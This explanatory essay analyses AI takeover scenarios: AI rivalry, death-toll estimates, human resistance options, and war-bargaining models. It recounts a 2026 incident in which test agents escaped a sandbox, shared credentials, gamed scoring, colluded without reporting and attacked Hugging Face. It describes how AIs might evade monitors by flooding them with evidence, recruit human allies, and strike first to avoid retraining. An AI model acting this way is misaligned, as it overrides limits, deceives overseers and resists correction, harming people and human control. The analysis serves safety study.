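Christiano considers rivalry between AIs the most likely cause of human death after a takeover, and such rivalry could make even a very short delay matter. An AI that waited three days while its rivals kept growing could fall behind them, even though the AIs would lose less than a trillionth of what they could ever reach if they all waited.

Suppose two equally large AIs have industries that grow at the same rate $g$, and one of them stops for a time $d$ to get people into shelters. If they later divide everything in proportion to the size of their industries, the one that stopped gets a share of

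$$\frac{1}{1+e^{gd}}.$$

The effect of three days depends on how fast industry is growing:

| Industry doubles every | Size lost by stopping for three days | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.5% | 49.9% |
| month | 7% | 48.3% |
| week | 26% | 42.6% |

The first row uses Damon Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year. Even at that rate, an AI that stops alone loses about 0.12% of all resources, more than a billion times what the two AIs would lose together if both stopped. Suppose both AIs care enough about people to give up a millionth of their resources, but no more. Each would stop if the other did too, but neither would stop alone, so people could die even though both AIs would have preferred to save them.

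The table also shows where Christiano's argument is strongest. A three-day lead is unlikely to decide a war when industry takes a year to double, unless the two sides are almost exactly matched, but it might be enough when industry doubles every week. If the losing side gets nothing, even a small lead could be worth far more than these shares suggest. An AI at war might also take energy and factories from people directly. Early on, when people still use much of what Earth produces, that could give it a bigger advantage than a few extra days.

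Concern for people could also fade if AIs competed with each other for a long time. Those that used no resources on people would grow slightly faster and could build more successors like themselves, so after many generations few AIs might still care.

All of this depends on the AIs failing to agree. If every AI promised to wait until people were safe, and each could check that the others were keeping the promise, the problem would go away. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks rival AIs could well agree to divide up the universe, but might leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another commenter sees no clear reason why AIs would cooperate with one another more easily than people do.

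If Soares is right that one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage, rivalry becomes much less of a danger, and survival depends on whether that AI cares about people in the right way, which he thinks is unlikely. Christiano is more hopeful that AIs will care about people but less hopeful that one of them will be free to act on that concern. Their disagreement about how suddenly AI will advance therefore affects which danger each worries about much more than whether they expect many deaths.

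### How many deaths to expect before any resistance

In Greenblatt's notes, industrial expansion has a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. His expected death toll from expansion is about 30% of all people. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, other outcomes in which a large share die contribute about 7, and outcomes with fewer deaths contribute roughly 7. AIs that actively want to kill people, or to do something equally bad to them, add an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction. These two causes make up the part of his overall 50% estimate that doesn't depend on human resistance. The rest comes from killing during takeover attempts or to keep power afterwards.

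He later became more pessimistic. In a comment, he put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%.

The critic who objected to his figures for trade would go much higher. That critic gives at most a 25% chance that AIs would be kind enough for people to survive. If trade adds a separate 10% chance, then the chance that at least one of them gives the AI a working motive is

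$$1-0.75\times0.90\approx33\%.$$

Taking off Greenblatt's 20% for impatience, mistakes and rivalry leaves about 26%. On those figures, mass death from expansion would be about 74% likely, two to three times as likely as Greenblatt thinks. (The critic also doubts that most people would see being uploaded as survival, which accounts for some of the gap.)

There is little evidence for any of these numbers. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and his estimates have changed a lot. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then said about a third, and later lowered it to perhaps 20%. He made these changes by reconsidering arguments, since no experiment could have shown which figure was right. But the range matters for judging resistance. Provoking an AI that would otherwise leave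 most people alive could lead to billions of deaths. People would have much less to lose by fighting if nearly everyone would die anyway.

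## When would people resist, and what could they do?

To stop a takeover, people have to notice what the AI is doing, see it as a threat, agree on a response and still have means that work. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of being met if the previous ones are. People would then act about 51% of the time ($0.8^3$) and succeed about 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). The gap matters because, about 10% of the time, people would give the AI a reason to attack them and then fail to stop it.

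Speed also matters, because containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give this warning in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the American research organisation RAND.

### How long people took to notice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the agents could exploit security flaws, and the agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet access. Willison (2026) uses an OpenAI conference talk to reconstruct how they got out, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

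In May, during training, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could save files in Artifactory, a service OpenAI used to supply its agents with software. A few days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking whether anyone had it. More agents found the notes and started writing their own. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 26 June, they found a way to run their own commands on the service. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI then cleaned up the service. By 8 July, the agents had found another place to leave messages.

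Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that more than 50 agents found the new message board within hours, and about 1,200 used it over the next several days. They shared tools and credentials and assigned one another work. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that Redwood Research reports OpenAI had launched.

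Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the break-in within 13 hours. OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in its internal investigation. Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that models from Anthropic, another AI developer, had also got into real organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April.

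Both companies then paused some of their work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| What happened | When | When people noticed | What they did |
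|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reached the internet | 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed at about that time | OpenAI later said that early signals could have triggered an earlier response |
| OpenAI agents broke into an internal software service | 26 June | 4 July, after an outage | OpenAI cancelled credentials, deleted the agents' messages and fixed the flaw |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI tightened security, paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest run |
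| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks |

Accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew. According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents broke into one system after another for two months without anyone realising. But Metz and Stone report that an internal team noticed the internet access in late May. The two accounts can both be true if the team saw one breach and nobody connected it with the others.

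OpenAI partly caused the delay by switching off some safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI says in its technical report that the monitoring it uses in its products would have flagged the attack. But an AI planning a takeover would probably hide more carefully than these agents, which tried to keep their plans secret yet left more than 70,000 messages and files for investigators to study. People also couldn't count on one agent to report another. Investigators found only a handful of the 1,200 agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

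None of these incidents was a bid for resources or power. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. Many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scoring. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the incidents at Anthropic similarly, as agents escaping to cheat on tasks. But OpenAI's agents did acquire passwords, control over computers and one another's help as means to a passing score. Omohundro's chess robot would break into other machines for much the same reason, so this is a small, real example of an instrumental goal.

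People also needed AI to find out what had happened. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they didn't catch it lying but weren't confident that they would have. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous", because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the week of the attack.

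An AI therefore wouldn't have to hide every trace of what it was doing. It might avoid detection by leaving more evidence than people can read and having another AI misread it.

### From a fault to a threat

Even when people notice an AI misbehaving, they may treat it as a fault to fix rather than a reason to resist. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 44 incidents in which agents at several companies had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had broken out of test environments, faked results or tried to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new experimental model that Willison describes as "highly persistent".

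Dismissing an incident in which an AI cheats on a test isn't necessarily irrational, because such cheating is a familiar problem in AI training and most incidents have done little damage. But that familiarity makes it harder to recognise a dangerous one. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, anyone who wants to raise the alarm must first convince others that the incident is serious enough, and those others often include people who would lose money from a shutdown.

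A growing number of incidents of AI misbehavior might not show how close a takeover is. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* compares the problem to a civil war. People who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid attacking alone when they would fail, and join together once they see a real chance of winning. AIs with the same strategy would mostly behave well until then. The few that misbehaved early might be the impatient or careless ones, and fixing those would leave the others in place.

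Cotra worries that little time is left. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Her percentage is an impression, and it's hard to say what distance to a takeover means for agents that were trying to pass a test.

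Still, some people did see a threat. Members of the US Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up a few weeks of work despite intense competition. That pause may be a sensible response to an incident that killed nobody, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if the danger were much greater and stopping would ruin them.

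### Agreeing on a response

Even when an attack is obvious, people can still disagree about whom to fight. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe Robot Insurgency, a two-hour RAND exercise they ran four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

In the first half, they learn that a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

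All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war, and in that case they wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. Stopping a rogue AI would require China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China could therefore threaten the country whose cooperation it needed most.

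Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything else, but they didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could organise such a shutdown with the companies that owned the machines. They wanted to strike back at the AI too, but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

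Two of the groups disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence. Others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. One group realised it might not be able to organise anything, because the AI would probably have compromised the phone and computer networks. In every run, at least some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI.

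The exercise is useful evidence about confusion, but fairly weak evidence about what a government would do. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. In the second half, the organisers also told everyone that AI was to blame, while a real government might still be arguing about it. The scenario was also unusually easy because the agents drew attention to themselves by killing people in a major city, which an AI hoping to win quietly would try to avoid.

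An AI could also prevent agreement by recruiting human allies. Karnofsky expects that AIs could do this through manipulation, blackmail, or honest promises to treat people well after winning. Those allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, so that the authorities would see only ordinary businesses. An AI might also win over a government, or become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries today. The opposition would then have to act against people as well as machines, and many of those people might not know what they were working for.

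### While an AI still needs people

Early on, people might be able to resist without weapons, by refusing to work. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would also doom itself. Its computers need electricity, and people run the power plants and make the spare parts.

Chips would be even harder to replace. According to AI Impacts, the processors that run AI last about five to seven years. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each step of making the most advanced ones. Much of what their engineers know isn't written down, and new engineers learn it by working alongside experienced ones. If processors last six years and their ages are evenly spread, an AI that lost its suppliers would have half as many after three years and none after six, though the power would probably fail much sooner.

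AI Impacts accepts that the AI might learn to do all this itself, but points out that the AI would have to test its skills before relying on them to survive. People would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or force the right workers to cooperate, but it would need a great many of them across many countries.

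A commenter replies that AI Impacts hasn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI could stockpile parts, run its chips less hard, or use older designs that are easier to manufacture. It also wouldn't have to persuade people of much, since most people who maintain power lines do it for wages and don't ask who uses the electricity.

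The point about testing also looks weaker once companies start automating their factories. In the robot economy that Binder describes, owners would pay AIs to learn every step of production, because whoever automated first would make the most money. An AI practising how to make chips without human help would look like a successful product.

Robots would end this dependence, perhaps quite suddenly. Suppose that making something takes $n$ steps and that no step can replace another. Output is then limited by the slowest step:

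$$Y=\min(y_1,y_2,\dots,y_n).$$

If people do only one step and refuse to work, $y_i$ for that step falls to zero and so does $Y$, even if robots do all the others. People could therefore keep much of their power to stop production until robots learned the last essential job, and then lose it almost at once. In practice, stockpiles and substitutes would weaken this effect. But people who judged their power by how much of the work they still did could be badly wrong about how long they had left to use it.

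An AI that needs human workers has a strong reason not to kill everyone, but it doesn't need all eight billion people to run the power grid and the chip factories. Those workers also need food, housing, transport and hospitals, so the AI would have to keep a fairly large society going. It would have much less reason to protect people in countries that contributed nothing to its supplies. Needing workers also wouldn't stop the AI from taking power while they carried on with their jobs.

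### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky thinks that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that training the first AI that can do roughly what a person can do at a computer takes $10^{30}$ operations, and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run

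$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\times 3.15\times10^{7}}\approx 3\times10^{8}$$

copies for a year, where $3.15\times10^7$ is the number of seconds in a year. That is about 300 million copies, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. They could earn money and use it to rent more computers, and they could do research on how to run more copies with the same hardware.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, which Karnofsky took from a forecast of AI arriving around 2036. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be about 30 million copies. That would still be an enormous number of skilled workers who never sleep and could all work on the same plan.

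People might hope to switch the AIs off. Karnofsky agrees that this threat makes things harder for the AIs, since most of them would run in a few places that people could attack. He thinks they would get around it by setting up a headquarters on property bought by allies. They might also use a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. With a modest amount of computing power safe from attack, they could recruit more allies, make money and develop weapons. If many people relied on AIs by then, switching off every suspicious one would also deprive defenders of much of their own workforce.

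Using fewer AIs wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If people kept human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, the rest would be available to any AI that escaped. It could copy itself onto a few servers, make money, and rent more servers through human helpers. From outside, the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm.

*Cold Takes* doesn't explain why AIs would attack so early instead of waiting until they were much stronger. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum essay, offers one possible reason. An AI that can't be sure a more capable successor would share its goals might decide that building one is too risky, and try to escape while it is still at roughly human level. People would then face an opponent they had some chance of stopping.

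Much of Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs working together, which he assumes without trying to show that it's likely. The Hugging Face attack lends this assumption some support, because hundreds of agents coordinated over a message board that nobody had planned for them. But they were working on similar problems and had much the same goal for a few days. It would be much harder for AIs with different goals, from rival companies, to keep a secret for years, and it might take only one of them telling people to reveal it.

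Karnofsky and AI Impacts disagree less than they seem to, because an AI that wins through numbers and human allies can keep the current staff running power stations and chip factories. If both are right, the first AIs capable of defeating humanity would still need many people alive. A takeover at that stage might kill far fewer people than one that came after robots had replaced human workers, unless the fighting escalated.

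### Last resorts

Once an AI no longer needs people and has copied itself around the world, cutting the power to one building wouldn't stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three extreme measures that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice.

The most violent option is to explode a nuclear weapon in space above a country, creating a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer doubts that this would reliably destroy an AI's computers, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably and nobody can know in advance how well it would work. Only the area directly below each explosion would get a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions. Harm to people is much more certain. They could lose electricity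 and communications over huge areas, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate. An AI with backups and shielded robots might recover faster than its opponents.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but very hard. Its designers built it to keep working when parts fail. Disrupting the systems that direct its traffic would require controlling many organisations at once, including a large number outside the United States. A clever AI could probably find other routes or manage without the address system that people rely on. Physically disconnecting everything would mean sending thousands of people to hundreds of sites, and private networks and satellites would remain. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services, traffic control and much of industry would lose systems they depend on. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from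 spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise that without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to fight AI with specialised AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter would have one big advantage, since people could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But if people gave the hunter enough freedom to win, it might go rogue too, and restrictions tight enough to prevent that might leave it too weak.

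Vermeer thinks the specialised AI is the most likely of the three to work, but he considers it highly speculative. He concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together beforehand and try to prevent that from happening.

His pessimism applies mainly to resistance that comes late. He assumes an AI that is already spreading globally, can survive without human maintainers and threatens people on a large scale. He deliberately leaves out both attempts to deter or persuade the AI and more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. Many of these would be far more useful early on, when they would also do much less damage.

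Resistance could therefore kill many people even if the AI never attacked anyone. Farms, water supplies and hospitals all need electricity, so a long blackout across a continent could cause a famine. Vermeer accepts the pulse only if it would harm the AI's plans more than humanity's efforts to survive. That condition would be very hard to meet if Greenblatt is right that most people would have about a 50% or greater chance of surviving a takeover.

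People could improve their chances by preparing in advance. Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise asked for backup systems for food, finance and health care, secure ways to communicate, and physical shutdown switches built into machines. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, another forum essay, discusses a more ambitious RAND proposal to protect critical infrastructure even against a superintelligence. If that worked, it would also protect people from a government or company that used an obedient AI to seize power. The essay is less confident than RAND that anyone could do it. But backups would be worth having even if they failed against the strongest AIs, because people who could live without the internet for a month would be able to switch it off much sooner.

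### When no moment for resistance comes

All these plans depend on people reaching a point where they decide whether to fight. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this point might never come. They point out that economies, governments and culture serve people partly because these systems need people to function. Companies need workers, for instance, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People also influence these systems more directly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence could weaken, even if no AI plans a takeover.

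Each loss could also make the others worse. Companies that made their money with AI could spend it on influencing politics, and new laws might then favour them over human workers. If people got most of their news and entertainment from AI, they might come to see all this as normal.

For example, suppose that the share of essential work done by people falls by a tenth every year. It would fall to about half its starting level after seven years and to 12% of it after 20. Nothing would be hidden, and no single year would look very different from the one before. Each step might be a company buying a cheaper service or a ministry adopting a better planning system, and most people might benefit at first. Any country that refused would risk falling behind the others. By the time enough people wanted to reverse the process, a strike might no longer do much, because hardly anyone would need their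 work.

Slow change also gives people more time to react, which is probably the best reason to doubt the argument. Voters have restricted profitable technologies before, including nuclear power. People who lost their jobs would surely complain, and in a democracy they would still be able to vote. For disempowerment to become permanent, people's political influence would have to fade before the losses became bad enough to unite them. That seems plausible if AI first makes almost everyone richer, but much less so if millions lose their incomes early on.

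Gradual disempowerment needn't end in a takeover or kill anyone. People who had lost all influence would pose little threat, so an AI would have little reason to attack them. But they would also have no way to stop industrial expansion from using up their farmland or overheating the planet. Some might turn to violence at that point because they had more reason to fight than ever, even though they would be least likely to win.

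## Would humans and AIs fight or reach a settlement?

Most conflicts of interest don't lead to war, because war destroys some of what both sides want. An AI that wanted people's resources might therefore get more by agreeing to divide them than by fighting for all of them, and people might keep more too. Whether the two sides could settle depends largely on whether they agreed about who would win a war and could trust each other to keep a deal.

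### What each side would accept

The political scientist James Fearon used this reasoning in 1995 to ask why rational states ever go to war. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies it to people and AIs of roughly human-level power.

Suppose that A and B both want a stock of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability $p$, war destroys a share $d$ of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. On average, A gets $p(1-d)$ from war and B gets $(1-p)(1-d)$. A will accept any larger share than that, and so will B. Since A can have whatever B doesn't need, both sides prefer peace if A's share $x$ satisfies

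$$p(1-d)<x<1-(1-p)(1-d).$$

A's share can be at most $1-(1-p)(1-d)$, because B would accept no less than $(1-p)(1-d)$. (Goldstein mistakenly gives B's minimum as the upper end of A's range.) If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, A's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The range is always $d$ wide, because $d$ is the fraction of the resources that the two sides save by not fighting.

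Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* points out that there is a range of settlements both sides would prefer to war, however likely each is to win, as long as war would destroy something of value. But the range can still be terrible for the weaker side. If people had a 5% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, they could get between 4% and 24% of them. If they had a 1% chance and war would destroy only 1%, they could get about 1% to 2%.

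A settlement that left people 2% of the world's energy could support everyone once an AI's industry had grown enormously. But people now use nearly all the energy the world produces, so the same settlement today could kill billions even without a war.

The formula leaves out deaths, which people would also count as a loss. They would therefore accept even less to avoid war, and an AI that didn't care about deaths could exploit this.

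### When the two sides disagree about who would win

The range can disappear if both sides are too optimistic. Let $p_A$ be A's own estimate of its chance of winning, and $p_B$ be B's estimate of A's chance. A wants at least $p_A(1-d)$, while B will give up at most $1-(1-p_B)(1-d)$. No division satisfies both if

$$p_A-p_B>\frac{d}{1-d}.$$

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a settlement is possible only when A's estimate of its own chance of winning is at most 25 percentage points higher than B's estimate of A's chance. For example, if A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is only 40%, A insists on at least 56% of the resources and B offers no more than 52%. They fight, even though both know that fighting is wasteful.

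The less destructive a war would be, the smaller the disagreement needed to cause it. A disagreement of just over five percentage points is enough to cause a war that would destroy 5% of the resources, but no disagreement is large enough to cause one that would destroy half of them. An AI that could attack people while leaving power stations and factories intact would therefore be harder to reach a settlement with, even if it were no more likely to win.

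Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree widely about who would win a war. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AIs have never fought a war that either side could learn from, and weapons would affect the two sides very differently, since a virus that kills people does nothing to a computer. Developers don't understand in detail how their systems reach decisions, and AIs often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is a reason to doubt that a government would know what a hostile AI could do.

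Goldstein acknowledges that two sides can be uncertain who would win and still agree on the odds, as when both guess 50%. But he expects people and AIs to analyse evidence differently, and he thinks many people would be overconfident because they don't see AIs as agents. In the example above, someone certain of defeating an AI would offer it at most 20% of the resources. The AI would then prefer to fight if it thought it had more than a 25% chance of winning.

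A very capable AI might accurately judge its odds of winning a war, but war could still break out if people misjudged those odds. The AI could try to correct their estimate by showing what it can do, but a demonstration can remove the advantage it reveals. If the AI proves it can break into a power grid, for example, engineers will fix the flaw it used. It may also prefer to look weak so that nobody tries to stop it, although this encourages people to refuse a deal.

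Goldstein suggests better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AIs work internally, and war games that include AIs. These would help people judge an AI's strength more accurately, but they would help much less if the AI noticed it was being tested and deliberately did badly.

### Fighting before the odds get worse

Even if both sides know the odds exactly, they may fight because the odds are about to change. Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first round also gets the resources in the second. War still destroys a fifth. People have an 80% chance of winning now, but AIs are improving so quickly that people will have only a 10% chance later. By fighting now, people can expect

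$$0.8\times2\times(1-0.2)=1.28.$$

If people keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first round, leaving the AI with nothing. In the second round, they would accept as little as $0.1\times0.8=0.08$ rather than fight, so peace might give them a total of only 1.08. The AI would give them up to 0.28 before it preferred war, but even then their total would be 1.28, the same as they could expect from fighting immediately. People therefore do better by fighting now unless they expect the AI to give them the full 0.28.

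The AI would be willing to promise people more. If people took everything now and half of the resources later, they would have 1.5 and the AI would have 0.5. Both would do better than if they fought now, which would give the AI only 0.32 on average. But by the second round the AI would be stronger and could expect 0.72 from a war, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.5. People can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise. This is a commitment problem, where both sides prefer a deal to war but cannot trust each other to keep it.

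People have less reason to fight if the change is small. If their chance of winning fell only from 80% to 70%, they could keep everything now and still get at least 0.56 later, for a total of at least 1.56, compared with 1.28 from war. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon showing that rational opponents may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power, and argues that sudden jumps are among the most dangerous shifts. He expects AIs to become stronger as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gaining abilities abruptly, and perhaps to improve much faster once AIs improve other AIs.

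States have fought preventive wars for similar reasons. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from becoming stronger, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a state could likewise attack a rival that was close to building a superintelligence, because the rival could not make a credible promise about how it would use the technology.

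The argument for preventive war is stronger when more is at stake later. If the second round were worth ten times as much as the first, people who expected the AI to offer them the minimum would prefer to fight now even with only a 21% chance of winning. But people care about more than resources. If the expected deaths halved the value of victory, fighting now in the original example would be worth only 0.64, and peace would be better. So people who cared a lot about avoiding deaths might wait, even if they knew waiting would make them weaker.

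An AI that is becoming stronger would usually want to wait too, but Goldstein worries that it might foresee a preventive attack and strike first. Even while AIs in general are gaining power, a particular AI may be about to lose all of its own because its developer plans to retrain or replace it. If it doesn't expect its successor to share its goals, it has much the same reason to act early as the people do.

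Some of the most obvious compromises would make the problem worse. People might ask for an off-switch, but an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute. An AI might ask for permission to improve itself, but even limited self-improvement would make it stronger. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over high ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives whoever holds it a military advantage.

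He recommends limiting how fast AIs improve. That would address the cause directly, since people have much less reason to fight now if they don't expect to be much weaker later. But rival companies and countries would have to trust one another to obey the limit, which is another commitment problem.

### Why a war might not stay limited

If fighting started, both sides might still want to limit it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. In each cell, the first number is the payoff for people and the second is the AI's.

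| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| People fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| People fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Humans and the AI both do best if both limit the war, but each would rather fight without limits than be the only one holding back. If people think the AI will show restraint with probability $r$, their expected payoff is $0.4r$ from restraint and $0.1+0.2r$ from total war, so restraint is better only if $r$ is above one half. The same is true for the AI, so a war could escalate simply because each side thought the other probably wouldn't hold back.

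Human enemies often solve this problem without a treaty. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they rely on focal points, which are obvious places to stop that each side expects the other to recognise. A shoreline is one, because an army has either crossed the water or it hasn't. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is another. No equally obvious stopping place separates a moderately large bombing campaign from a slightly larger one.

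Many focal points also work because each side can retaliate in kind. A government may spare enemy cities partly so that the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack it without killing other people. People also can't deter an AI from using biological weapons by threatening to use them against it.

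Without such limits, a war could kill far more people than either side needed to kill to win. AIs trained on human writing would at least know the rules people use, but that knowledge alone wouldn't give them a reason to obey those rules.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry. Governments could publish a list matching each human city with a group of data centres, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. Alternatively, they could give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. The list might work if the AI needed those data centres, but it would be useless if the AI had copies elsewhere.

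### The case for trade

Matthew Barnett of the AI startup Mechanize, whose online debate with Wei Dai partly inspired *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is more optimistic. He argues that most people are fairly selfish and differ enormously in power, yet they rarely kill one another for resources, because they lose less by settling disputes through the law than by fighting. A capable AI could get rich by selling its work. It might also want to protect property rights in general, since other AIs could rob it and newer models will eventually make it obsolete too. Similarly, societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would fear losing their own savings later.

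The argument is weakest in assuming that AIs would need to include people in these arrangements. They could respect one another's property while taking everyone else's, as many human societies have done to outsiders. Young people have a reason to include the old because they expect to grow old themselves, but no AI expects to become human. Barnett doubts that AIs would form a single group against humanity. If he is right, some of them might defend human property to protect their own.

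Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, don't think peace would happen by default. Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it, and the state will back the company if the AI resists. They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

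Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, then after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because the winner could destroy the courts. A right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably prevent a fight either, because it helps the AI only by taking something from people, who might later change their minds.

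That comparison is too favourable to trade. It assumes that the gains from trade keep growing, while the winner of a war gets a one-time payoff of 5,000. A real AI that won could use everything it captured to produce more, so trade would have to be worth more to it than what it could produce alone. According to the paper, cooperation also requires trade with no known end. If an AI expects to be able to win easily in five years, people have reason to doubt that it will keep trading after that, so they again have a motive to attack preventively.

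Even in Salib and Goldstein's best case, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because neither side wants to be peaceful while the other attacks. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should cooperate only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to cooperate. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. They therefore want governments to grant these rights early, while doing so still requires a sacrifice and is a convincing sign of good faith.

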